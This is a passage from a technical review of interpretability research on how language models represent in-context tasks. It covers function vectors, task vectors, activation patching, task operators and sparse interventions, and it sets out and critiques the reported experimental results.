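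Averaging over tasks can also exclude heads that matter for only one task. Suppose a head raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.2 when the task is to name capitals and does nothing for 49 other tasks. Its average effect is 0.004, so it will probably not rank in the top 20. This problem does not affect lexical task heads, because Yang and colleagues select them separately for each task.

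The heads with the largest average effects can therefore differ between examples and instructions, while another set of heads supplies the same word for the task in both. Both findings are also consistent with that of Opiełka and colleagues, because one head can take part in every prompt format and still produce a different vector in each.

#### Alternatives to average indirect effect

Even when prompts contain only instructions, the choice of method changes which heads appear to matter. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of selecting heads and two ways of inserting their outputs, in instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

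Their alternative to average indirect effect uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the model's answer backwards through the network. A head scores highly if the answer depends on the head's attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". This method selected mostly different heads, and zero-shot accuracy with the resulting vectors was up to 19.4 percentage points higher. The method was also about 500 times faster on average, because it needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt, whereas average indirect effect needs a separate run for every head.

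The gain in accuracy depended on using one set of heads for all tasks. With a common set chosen by average indirect effect, translation and capitalisation hardly worked. When Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, the two methods performed about equally well. This supports the idea that averaging over tasks hides heads that matter for only a few of them.

Researchers usually add a function vector at a single layer, although the heads whose outputs it sums belong to different layers. Pham and colleagues instead inserted each head's average output at that head's own place in the network, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. Some failures of function vectors may therefore come from adding the outputs at the wrong depth rather than from choosing the wrong heads.

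Heads can also be selected without using the answer. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) estimate what a head would typically add to a token, then rank heads by how far their actual output departs from this estimate. Vectors built from the top-ranked heads transferred tasks about as well as those built from causally selected heads. Since different sets of heads can produce working vectors, the success of one set is weak evidence that the model depends on that set in particular.

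### Sixteen heads and an abstract rule

With antonyms or capitals, a vector can succeed partly by favouring a certain kind of word. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) avoids this by using rules about arbitrary words. Each example is a sequence of three words. Under the rule ABA the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The query gives two words, and only the examples indicate which one to repeat.

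Earlier research had found three groups of heads that handle such rules. Abstraction heads encode the pattern of each example independently of its words, induction heads continue the pattern at the query, and retrieval heads fetch the word that belongs there. Wessel recorded the outputs of seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads in Gemma 2 2B on prompts with ten examples, then patched them into zero-shot prompts. Patching these 16 of the model's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. Patching random heads from outside the three groups left accuracy for ABA below 1%.

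The zero-shot prompt contained the same two query words as the prompt that supplied the activations, so the retrieval heads' activations may have already contained the answer. Wessel tested this by patching the retrieval heads alone, which gave only 18% for ABA. Most of the effect therefore depends on the induction heads, though their output could still make a transferred answer more effective.

A cleaner test is to patch only the induction heads, using prompts with entirely different words. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy for ABA was 36% with this patch and 39% when the words matched, so the heads' output there is almost independent of the words. In Gemma, the patch kept 73% of its effect with different words, and in Qwen3 4B it kept about half (measured on ABB).

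The examples mostly strengthened heads that were already active. From one example to ten, the effect of Gemma's leading induction head on ABB grew about eightfold, while the highest-ranked heads stayed largely the same. This resembles the growing activity that Yang and colleagues observed in lexical task heads.

#### Disabling the heads that respond

Wessel also built a function vector for each rule from 29 heads in Gemma 2 2B, multiplied it by 25, and added it at layer 12 while the model processed zero-shot prompts. Wessel then set the output of one group of heads to zero and measured accuracy again.

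| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1% | 11% |
| With function vector | 86% | 89% |
| With function vector, induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| With function vector, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 29% |

The function vector can largely replace the induction heads, but it works poorly without the heads that fetch the word. This supports the view of Todd and colleagues that a function vector triggers a procedure that other parts of the model carry out. They had found that adding the vector in late layers has little effect, as expected if too few layers remain to respond. Disabling those heads would probably harm ordinary few-shot prompts too, so the drop in performance isn't evidence of anything specific to function vectors.

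The multiplier of 25 may also help explain the failure in Gemma 3. Wessel chose it because the effect levelled off at about that strength. Gemma 2 is an older family, and the rules are much simpler than most of the tasks Li and colleagues used, but repeating their experiment with vectors 10 or 25 times as strong would be an easy test of their explanation.

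## Tasks with several answers or reasoning steps

Naming an antonym or a capital takes only a word or two, so a task vector at the colon before the answer has to influence only the next few tokens. Li and colleagues tested how far this influence extends by transplanting task vectors for sixteen tasks whose answers have two to five parts.

Ten of these are longer versions of familiar tasks. In two, the model must give three antonyms or three product makers in a row. In another two, it must give a list without its colour or its fruit, and in the remaining six it must select, reverse or shift the words of a list. The other six are mixed tasks, which require a different operation on each word of the query. Three of them combine two operations, and three combine three.

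Restored accuracy was much lower than on tasks with short answers. It is an average over the parts of each answer, which makes it hard to interpret. A vector that always produced the first part and never a later one would score

(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/3) ÷ 6, or about 42%

on the mixed tasks. Li and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy separately for each part, using only queries that the model answered completely correctly with eight examples. On some of the repeated and list tasks, the model continued correctly after the first part. On others it got only the first part right, and this pattern was strongest in the mixed tasks, where it appeared in every model. Function vectors had the same limitation in Qwen3.

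### One mixed task step by step

In one mixed task, the model must give an antonym, then a capital, then a French translation. For the query "upper, Greece, artists", the correct answer is "lower, Athens, artistes".

1. The transplanted vector takes effect at the colon, and the model writes "lower". The vector has conveyed that the first word needs an antonym.
2. The model writes a comma. In a few-shot run, attention heads at this comma can draw on the examples, in which a capital always follows the first comma. The zero-shot prompt has no examples. Heads in later layers can still read from the patched colon, but this is usually not enough to produce "Athens".
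3. At the second comma, the model needs to know that a translation comes next. Again, the examples would have provided this information.

The colon's vector may still contain traces of the later steps. In Gemma 3 27B, the vectors for single antonyms, three antonyms and mixed tasks that begin with an antonym are close together but distinguishable. Li and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect the vocabulary of the other words or information about what comes next.

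The model's own output may also help explain why it continues repeated tasks but stops on mixed ones. Once it has answered "fall, everybody, intact" with "rise", the prompt contains an example of an antonym, and the model could continue the pattern even if the vector no longer influenced it. In the mixed task, the same tendency would cause errors, because after writing "lower" the model would give an antonym for "Greece" too. One could test this by writing the correct first word into a zero-shot prompt, without a vector, and measuring how often the model continues correctly.

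### Vectors at the commas

If the model forms a new representation at each comma, a vector taken from that comma should restore the next part of the answer. Li and colleagues replaced the activations at commas in zero-shot answers with those from the matching commas in eight-shot prompts. For comparison, they also placed the colon's vector at the commas. The table gives average accuracy on the mixed tasks.

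| Model | Matching comma: next part | Matching comma: later parts | Colon: next part | Colon: later parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

A vector from the first comma can make the model write "Athens", but it has almost no effect on whether the model writes "artistes". This suggests that the task description is spread over several tokens, each covering the next step. If the colon held the whole sequence in a usable form, transplanting its vector alone would have been enough.

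The near-zero scores for the colon's vector are weaker evidence than they seem. If that vector mainly makes the model produce an antonym, the model will answer wrongly after a comma even if the vector also contains information about the capital.

Even the vectors from matching commas restored less accuracy than task vectors do on the corresponding single tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may need the information at both the colon and the comma. They intervened only at the commas, so a natural next experiment would be to replace the vectors at both positions. They also conclude that steering a model through a task with several parts may require intervening again at each boundary.

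### Three thousand tasks

The mixed tasks are artificial, since few users would ask for an antonym followed by a capital. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) tested task vectors on a much wider range of requests and found that a single vector often fails.

The tasks come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses written by an OpenAI model. A Qwen model filtered out instructions that allow fewer than 30 different inputs or whose answers are hard to check. Two Qwen models then wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each of the 3,096 remaining tasks, which include classifying topics and rewriting sentences.

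For each test, Tikhonov and colleagues took a vector from a prompt with seven examples and inserted it into a zero-shot prompt for an eighth input. They repeated this ten times per task on Llama-3-8B. Since many of the tasks have no single correct answer, a language model scored each output from 0 to 10 on format and again on correctness.

In a search over 1,000 of the tasks, vectors worked best at layer 15, but even there the average correctness score was below 3. Format scores were consistently higher, so a vector often conveyed what kind of answer to give but not how to find the right one.

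Some tasks transferred well. With a vector, the model turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water", as it did with examples. But when the task was to label the parts of speech in a sentence, the model with the vector just repeated the sentence, while with examples it labelled every word.

#### Filling in a form

A vector may fail because noise obscures its task information, or because some of that information is at other tokens. To distinguish these explanations, Tikhonov and colleagues designed a task with clearly separate parts. The input describes a car, and the output is a record in JSON, a format for storing data in named fields. The record always gives the car's colour, a city and the car's model, in that order. Only the examples show which fields to include.

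At each step of the answer, researchers replaced the current token's activation at layer 15 with each of the activations from the last example's answer in turn. The same token, `":"`, comes before all three values, but in the case they illustrate, the activation saved before each value produced only the corresponding value correctly. For example, the one saved before the colour produced the correct colour but not the city or the model. The first activation that worked came from the opening brace, not from the arrow before the answer, which is the usual source of a task vector.

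They then measured the average probability of the correct next token on 100 pairs of few-shot prompts and test descriptions.

| Correct next token | No vector | One task vector | Separate vector for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
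| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single task vector made almost no difference at any step. The probabilities seem to have been computed with all the preceding text correct, since the model rarely chose "city" as a field name by itself but often gave the right city afterwards. The written field name alone is evidently a strong cue, which supports the idea that a model can continue some answers from their text without further use of a vector.

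The results for the field names are weaker evidence than those for the values. The word "color" follows the opening brace in every example, so the saved activation may encode just that word, and the experiment would then transfer an answer instead of a task. The values (colour, city and model) differ between cars, so the separate vectors, which raised the average probability for these values from 0.32 to 0.79, must have conveyed which kind of detail to look for in the new description.

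The comparison also favours the separate vectors, because each one enters just before the token it should affect. A fairer test would insert the arrow's vector at every step too. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment, inserting the colon's vector at the commas, and the vector failed.

### Activations from written reasoning

Models often solve harder problems by writing out their reasoning before the answer. Each token of that reasoning has its own activations, which could represent what to do, an intermediate result, or both.

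In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B arithmetic word problems with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the answer alone. They saved the activation at each token of the written reasoning, then used it to overwrite the activation at the last token of the answer-only prompt for the same problem.

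At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. These rates are less impressive given that a typical problem allowed more than 2,000 combinations of token and layer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the experiment to 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. The 9,120 questions include logic puzzles, date calculations and film recommendations. On average, 17% of the activations produced the correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. In Llama, the share ranged from 4% for identifying geometric shapes to 47% for evaluating Boolean expressions.

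These shares are lower than the models' accuracy on direct-answer prompts without a patch, which was 46% in Llama and 52% in Qwen. Patching therefore lowered accuracy on average, partly because a patched run that gave no readable answer counted as wrong. In both models, the share of successful patches was higher than the unpatched accuracy only on arithmetic word problems and multi-step arithmetic expressions.

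#### Predicting which activations work

Mehrafarin and Konstas used one probe for each task and scored it by how often it ranked a successful activation above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. On new questions, the probes averaged 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, but the Qwen probe for judgements about causes scored only 0.52.

The control that shuffles labels within each position showed that position in the reasoning explains little of this. The kind of token might explain more. For Llama on the arithmetic word problems, Mehrafarin and colleagues found that 42% of patches from verbs succeeded, compared with 16% of those from punctuation. A probe could exploit this difference just by recognising verbs.

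Probes also beat chance on tasks they had not been trained on, in 587 of 600 task pairs in each model, but their average score fell to 0.66 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen. Successful activations therefore have something in common across tasks, though much of what the probes detect is specific to one task.

### Separating the task from a partial solution

Patching an activation from written reasoning into a direct-answer prompt can succeed even if the activation does not carry the task, because the prompt already contains the full question. The activation might instead make the model reason before it answers, or supply an intermediate result or the answer itself.

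The outputs after a patch give some indication of which it is. In Llama, activations from the first quarter of the reasoning led the model to write a full solution in 22% of cases, and 67% of these solutions were correct. Activations from the last quarter did so in 10% of cases. In nearly half of cases, they led the model to give just a short answer, which was correct 15% of the time.

When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed longer outputs, patching from one location in the first quarter solved 71% to 80% of the problems, depending on the length limit. Patching from any single location in the later quarters solved at most 24%. The model has calculated little by the first quarter of its reasoning, so activations from there probably convey an approach to the problem more than a partial solution. When the limit was below 25 tokens, patching from the last quarter solved the most problems, as one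 would expect if its activations contain results, but this required trying at least 50 locations.

Part of the effect does not depend on the activation's content. In a sample of 100 problems, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the activations used in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still led to the correct answer. A large enough disturbance may sometimes make the model ignore the instruction not to show its steps.

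#### Directions for a question and for a task

Mehrafarin and Konstas also combined the activations from each question's reasoning into one direction. If c⁺ is the average of the activations that worked and c⁻ the average of those that failed, the direction is

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Rotating the activation at the end of the direct-answer prompt to point along d, without changing its length, raised accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Ordinary written reasoning scored 69% and 77%, respectively. The outputs after rotation averaged 19 tokens, about a tenth as many as the written reasoning.

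However, constructing d requires knowing which patches gave the correct answer, so the method cannot solve new questions. This knowledge also gives the method an advantage over ordinary reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, for example, d might work simply because it encodes "yes".

Averaging d over all the questions in a task should cancel the individual answers and preserve what the questions have in common. Using the averaged direction did not improve accuracy, which was 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen. Most of the benefit therefore depends on information about the particular question, such as an intermediate result or the answer. The activations may still contain information about the task, since a task description would add little to a prompt that already states the question.

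The two arithmetic tasks are exceptions. In Llama, the averaged direction raised accuracy from 9% to 32% on word problems and from almost zero to 48% on arithmetic expressions. Gains in Qwen were similar. The common component in these tasks may be a tendency to write out the calculation, which the direct-answer prompt discourages.

A cleaner test would patch an activation from the reasoning about one question into the direct-answer prompt for another, as in the experiment with "hot" and "big", and check which question the model answers.

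*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides more direct evidence that models use the intermediate results they write down. It reports that replacing an intermediate value in the written reasoning often changes the final answer accordingly. Because this intervention changes the text, it shows that later steps depend on the written value, but it does not show how much of the solution any single activation contains.

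Repeating one intervention throughout an answer does not make it work for tasks whose steps change. When Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the activation fully towards c⁺ at every generated token, instead of only once before the answer, accuracy fell to 6% in both models. The successful interventions at the commas and in the JSON records used a different vector for each step.

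## Intervening at many positions at once

The vectors at the commas and in the JSON records took effect one after another, as the model wrote its answer. Researchers can also change activations at many positions in the prompt at once. Cheng and Zhang did this with pairs of few-shot prompts that show different tasks. Replacing a single activation never made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct switch to the other task, but replacing the activations at all the example answers sometimes did.

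### Two few-shot prompts with different tasks

Cheng and Zhang averaged the activations at each position over ten prompts that each gave five examples of capitalising a word ("cat" becomes "CAT"). They then put the averages into a prompt that gave five examples of repeating a word ("dog" becomes "dog dog"). If the query in that prompt is "bird", the answer "BIRD" counts as transfer, because it is correct for the capitalisation task. The answer "bird bird" means that the model still performed the repetition task.

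Replacing one activation at a time, at either the last token of the final example or the first token of the query, produced 0% transfer at all 28 layers. Overwriting the layer 14 activation at the last token of the final example with zeros or random numbers left accuracy at 100%, so that activation was not necessary.

Replacing many activations together at layer 8 gave very different results. The figures below are for capitalisation into repetition.

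| Activations replaced at layer 8 | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Words of the example queries | 0% |
| The final example only | 0% |
| All example answers | 94% |
| All example queries and answers | 96% |

The two high figures come from 50 prompts each, too few to tell them apart.

This pair of tasks is one of the most favourable. Cheng and Zhang report an average of only 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs. Their table of individual results, which uses ten prompts per pair, averages about 12%, and seven pairs account for more than four fifths of the table's total.

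Many of the zeros are probably uninformative, because the query belongs to the receiving prompt and the other task may have no answer to it. For example, the word "bird" can't be doubled, so doubling could hardly transfer into a task about words, and it never does. Capitalisation transfers into doubling in 100% of cases, but a number has no capital form, so the model could get this result by copying the number. This mismatch between tasks and queries is a simpler explanation for the asymmetry than Cheng and Zhang's suggestion that capitalisation has a more general format than doubling.

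#### How many answers the swap has to cover

Replacing only some of the answer tokens rarely works. Cheng and Zhang tested this on three pairs with high transfer. The average transfer rate was 1% when they replaced seven randomly chosen tokens, 10% with ten, and 90% with all of them (about nineteen). They conclude that every answer token contributes necessary information.

The steep rise may have another explanation. After a swap of ten tokens, the other nine still show the receiving prompt's original task, and attention heads in later layers can read from them. The rise may therefore mean that a few unswapped tokens are enough to preserve the original task, not that the new task is spread across many tokens. Filling the remaining answer positions with neutral activations, such as averages over all eight tasks, would help separate the two explanations.

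#### Noise at single tokens

Cheng and Zhang also added random noise with three times the normal standard deviation to one activation at a time. Noise at the last example token did not reduce accuracy at any layer. Noise at the first query token reduced accuracy by 53 to 100% in layers 0 to 14, but by at most 7% from layer 16 onwards. In their view, the query position is necessary for the task, while no single example position is.

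The noise at the query may have prevented the model from reading it, which would make the model fail at any task. The result for the example token is less ambiguous because four other examples remain intact and are enough to identify the task.

### Output templates

Cheng and Zhang then varied the format of the answers while keeping the operation the same or similar.

| Answers in the source prompts | Answers in the receiving prompt | Transfer |
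|---|---|---|
| "CAT" | "CAT." | 0% |
| "5" (length of a word) | "five" | 0% |
| "cat cat" | "cat, cat" | 90% |
| "cat cat" | "cat cat cat" | 0% |
| "positive" or "negative" | "good" or "bad" | 100% |
| "positive" or "negative" | "+" or "−" | 55% |

They conclude that the example answers encode an output template, such as "one word" or "word, separator, word", rather than an abstract task. A template transfers to another prompt only if the two prompts have compatible formats. They add that the template must still be abstract, since it transfers between the answers "positive" and "good".

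That last result seems to support the opposite conclusion. If "transfer" has its usual meaning here, the model wrote "positive" in a prompt whose examples use "good", so the activations carried the specific label words with them.

Some of the failures may occur because the answers' tokens don't line up. A full stop is probably its own token, and the source answers have no activation to put in its place. The swap would then leave the receiving prompt's full stops unchanged, and the model could keep writing them. Similarly, three repetitions of a word have more tokens than two repetitions. But the number of tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because transfer between sentiment and antonym answers was only 10%, even though both have one token.

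A control experiment is also evidence against a strict template. Cheng and Zhang shuffled the source activations among the positions before inserting them. They report 0% transfer in the text, but their table shows 55% for capitalisation into repetition, compared with 95% in the correct order. They attribute the 55% to shuffled activations that happened to land in compatible positions. But if over half of the effect remains after shuffling, much of it cannot depend on the exact arrangement of words and separators. Activations from random sources and noise of matching size gave 0%, so the content of the activations matters.

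### The position that the swap left out

When Hendel and colleagues inserted task vectors at the token just before the answer, the vectors usually overrode conflicting examples. Cheng and Zhang never tested that position, so the failure of single-position swaps does not refute task vectors.

Cheng and Zhang suggest that earlier vectors worked because averaging over prompts captures distributed information. But they also averaged over ten prompts in their single-position experiment, and the intervention still failed.

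*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) comes closer to the missing test. Kim saves the output of a late perceptron layer at the final query token of a prompt that pairs names with foods, then substitutes it for the corresponding output in a prompt that pairs names with sports. Kim reports that the type of task transfers completely. However, the score is the combined probability of a fixed list of 50 food words, so a general shift towards food vocabulary is enough to raise it. The intervention also comes at least three quarters of the way through the network, where the activation may already favour particular answers.

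### Replaying the effect of the examples

A swap moves everything at a position, including traces of the particular words in the source prompts. The task operators of Xiong and colleagues, which follow from the formula for attention, isolate what the examples contribute to each attention head.

Take one head at one token of the query. It computes a score sᵢ for each position i and copies that position's value vector vᵢ with weight exp(sᵢ) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of exp(sᵢ) over all positions. The head's output u then splits into two sums:

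u = Σ (exp(sᵢ) ÷ Z) vᵢ over positions outside the examples + Σ (exp(sᵢ) ÷ Z) vᵢ over the examples

Call the second sum b. The first is almost what the head would produce if it ignored the examples. In that case, the weights outside the examples would have to add up to 1, so the denominator would be Z′, the sum of exp(sᵢ) over those positions alone:

u′ = Σ (exp(sᵢ) ÷ Z′) vᵢ over positions outside the examples

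The first sum therefore equals u′ multiplied by Z′ ÷ Z. Writing w for this fraction gives

u = w·u′ + b

Here w is the share of attention that a head gives to tokens outside the examples, and b is what the head copies from the examples. Using single numbers in place of vectors, suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the examples, their average value is 10, and the head would output 3 without them. Then w = 0.4, b = 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the output is 0.4 × 3 + 6 = 7.2.

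This equation is exact, but it would also hold for an untrained transformer. In principle, restoring the recorded w and b at every head and position in a zero-shot run on the same query would recreate the few-shot run layer by layer. The empirical claim is that values recorded on some queries also work on others.

#### Replay on new queries

Xiong and colleagues average w and b over 32 prompts, each with the same eight examples and a different query. Each format token after the examples gets its own averages, the words of the query share one set, and the tokens the model generates share another. In a zero-shot run on a new query, the researchers multiply each head's output by the average w and add the average b. The change to each head's output therefore depends on the query, even though w and b are fixed.

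The averages are reasonable summaries. Across four models and three tasks, the standard deviation of w was less than a tenth of its mean for 81% of the combinations of layer, token and head. For 92% of the combinations, the vectors b from different prompts had an average cosine similarity above 0.9.

Both parts of the operator, rescaling and addition, are usually necessary. At the format tokens of Qwen3-4B, either one alone gave 0% accuracy on all five tasks that do not require reasoning. The exception is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Rescaling alone, which copies no vector from the examples, reached 79.8% there, compared with 79.6% for both parts together and 74.5% zero-shot.

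#### Simple, algorithmic and reasoning tasks

The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B. MATH500 consists of competition mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.

| Task | Zero-shot | One task vector | Task operators | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 49.2% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Plurals | 0% | 64.8% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Capitalisation | 0% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
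| Reversing a list | 0% | 9.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 9.4% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 58.8% | 73.7% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| MATH500 | 19.0% | 26.0% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 21.2% | 22.7% | 33.3% | 34.9% |

One task vector restores most of few-shot accuracy on the first three tasks, but very little on the two list operations. On the reasoning tasks, a comparison with few-shot accuracy alone is misleading because the model solves many problems without examples. Qwen3-4B shows this clearly on GSM8K, where it scores 74.53% zero-shot, 81.05% with a task vector and 89.39% few-shot:

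recovery ratio = 81.05 ÷ 89.39 = 91%

share of gap closed = (81.05 − 74.53) ÷ (89.39 − 74.53) = 6.52 ÷ 14.86 = 44%

Without any intervention, the recovery ratio would already be 83%. Task operators raise accuracy to 86.20%, which closes 79% of the gap to few-shot accuracy. The two measures differ more for Llama-3.1-8B, where a task vector raises GSM8K accuracy from 37.9% to 41.3%, compared with 80.1% for few-shot prompting. The recovery ratio is 52%, but the task vector closes only 8% of the gap.

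Much of the operators' advantage on GSM8K comes from intervening while the model writes. A task vector acts only once, before a solution that may be hundreds of tokens long. In Qwen3-4B, applying the operators only at the format tokens gave 79.6% accuracy, slightly less than a single task vector gave. Applying them at the generated tokens too raised this to 85.4%, close to the full result.

Some of the gain may come from the form of the answer rather than from better reasoning. The scoring method searches for the words "The answer is", which every example contains but the zero-shot prompt does not request. When Xiong and colleagues applied the GSM8K operators to MATH500 in Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 51.2%, the same as with operators from MATH500 itself. They take this as a sign of a reusable reasoning component, but it could also be that both sets of operators make the model end with the expected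 phrase. On GPQA-Diamond, where the answer is a letter, accuracy was only 21.7% with the GSM8K operators, compared with 33.3% with operators from GPQA-Diamond itself.

Operators also help little on tasks where few-shot examples help little. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, examples raise zero-shot accuracy by only 1.2 points, and the operators lower it by 2.2 points.

#### The importance of a site

To find out where the operators matter, Xiong and colleagues switch them off at one site at a time, where a site is one layer at one token position. They measure the loss L, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the answer it gave when the prompt included examples.

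recovery = (L_zero-shot − L_without site) ÷ (L_zero-shot − L_all sites)

importance = 1 − recovery

If the loss is 3.0 without operators, 1.0 with all of them and 1.2 when one site is missing, the loss falls by 1.8 without that site, compared with 2.0 with every site included. Recovery is therefore 1.8 ÷ 2.0, or 90%, and the site's importance is 10%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the important sites for capitalisation are mostly format tokens in a few layers. For reversing a list, they include many of the query's tokens, and for removing duplicates, they are mainly generated tokens in the middle layers. This measure can miss a site whose contribution another site duplicates, as in the OR gate of Heimersheim and Nanda, so sites it doesn't identify as important may still contribute to the task.

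### A circuit for looking up labels

Task operators show which positions matter but not what the heads compute there. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces that computation for one narrow kind of task. A prompt might contain complaints and compliments, each followed by an arrow and an invented label, "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The model then has to label a new sentence, and it could not have learned in training that "foo" marks a compliment.

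They describe the process in Qwen3-4B roughly as follows.

1. At each label token, about twenty heads in the middle layers add the class of the preceding sentence, complaint or compliment. The token's residual stream then holds both the class and the label.
2. At the final arrow, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in later layers compare this class with the classes at the label tokens. They attend most to the tokens that match and copy the labels from there.

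In attention, the class determines the label token's key and the label determines its value, so the prompt works like a small lookup table.

#### Separating the class from the label

Gao and Gao test this account by changing one thing in a prompt and patching only the resulting keys or values into a run on the original prompt. They measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other. The table shows how much the margin changes in Qwen3-4B, first when the model runs on the whole changed prompt, and then when they patch only the keys or values that eight of the later heads read at the label tokens.

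| Change to the prompt | Whole change | Keys only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one example sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The rows come from different sets of prompts, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. Exchanging the labels has its effect through the values, while changing a sentence has its effect through the keys. When the new sentence belonged to the same class as the old one, the margin barely moved (+0.08), so the keys reflect the class rather than the exact wording.

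Patching keys and values at the label tokens in every layer exactly reproduces the effect of exchanging the labels. As Gao and Gao point out, this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so once the keys and values there are replaced in every layer, the remaining positions receive the same input as in the other prompt. Only patches restricted to certain layers, or to keys or values alone, provide evidence about the model.

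This argument makes Cheng and Zhang's main result less surprising. Capitalisation and repetition prompts have the same kinds of words in their queries and differ mainly in their answers. Replacing all the answers at an early layer is therefore close to changing the prompt itself, while replacing the queries changes almost nothing relevant. The intervention could still have failed, because it was made at only one layer. Its success shows that heads above layer 8 still read the task from the answers.

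#### Many weak heads and a few strong ones

Disabling twenty of the heads that look up labels lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. None of the label heads contributed more than 0.09 on its own. Gao and Gao found that no head in the model directly contributes more than 0.2 to the margin, so at least seven heads must contribute to a margin of 1.3.

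Other steps are concentrated in fewer heads. When the new sentence changes class, the outputs of two heads account for 40% of the effect. The circuit also contains about two dozen heads that work against the most recent label. Disabling them nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

Another signal affects whether the lookup happens. If no label occurs twice in the prompt, the later heads attend mostly to the prompt's first token and copy nothing useful. Gao and Gao found a direction at the final arrow that indicates whether a label has repeated. Adding it to prompts without repeated labels raised the attention scores of the matching labels, relative to the first token, by 1.75 to 3.65 in three of the heads. A random direction of the same length changed these relative scores by at most 0.2.

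#### What the circuit leaves out

To test whether the identified heads are sufficient, Gao and Gao kept 79 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads active at the final arrow and replaced the output of the others with values from a different prompt. This preserved 49 to 59% of the margin, depending on the labels. They then added 110 heads found in a search that used real words as labels. The margin now exceeded the intact model's, because many of the excluded heads normally reduce it.

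The test also leaves every earlier position intact, including the label tokens, so it applies only to how the model reads the table, not to how the model builds it.

The main experiments cover two classes, short sentences, at most twelve examples and base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A formula that predicted the heads' attention well with twelve examples overestimated it with eighteen examples for over 90% of heads. Disabling the heads that detect repeated labels removed only about half of the difference in the repeat signal, and the source of the other half is unknown.

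Gao and Gao do not test whether any activation transfers the task to a zero-shot prompt. In their account, no single token has to hold the whole rule, because the pairing of compliments with "foo" is spread over the label tokens. A vector from the final arrow might carry only the label for its own query. Antonyms are different because the model has already learned that "small" is the opposite of "big". The examples only have to indicate which relation to use, and one vector could hold that information.

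### When a task representation counts as sparse

"Sparse" can refer to tokens, layers, heads or single numbers within an activation, so an intervention can be sparse in one respect and distributed in another. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean a single number in a head's output. They changed at most a few neurons per head, all at the last token but in many layers. Their method starts from the average difference between few-shot and zero-shot activations, then repeatedly adjusts which neurons to change and by how much to make the correct answer more likely.

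With 64 neurons, average accuracy was 86 to 98% in three models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, depending on the model and the kind of task. Qwen3 8B has about 147,000 neurons in total. Function vectors averaged at most 63% in the two models where Ernst and colleagues could test them, even at the best layer for each task. The scoring covers only the first token of each answer. With fewer than 64 neurons, spreading them over several layers worked much better than keeping them in one, but with 64 or more, a single layer was enough.

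Ernst and colleagues left out function vectors for the third model, Gemma 3 4B, because its extra normalisation step after attention prevents their direct use. Changing neurons before that step worked well, so the model's attention heads at the last token can deliver a task.

Optimisation finds settings that produce correct answers, whether or not the model reaches similar settings when it reads examples. The task operators use values from ordinary few-shot runs and look much less sparse. Keeping only the most important 1% of sites reduced accuracy almost to zero for nearly every model and task. About 20% of sites were enough for capitalisation and reversing a list. For removing duplicates in Qwen3-8B, 20% of sites worked better than all of them (82.8% compared with 65.6%), presumably because the other sites interfered.

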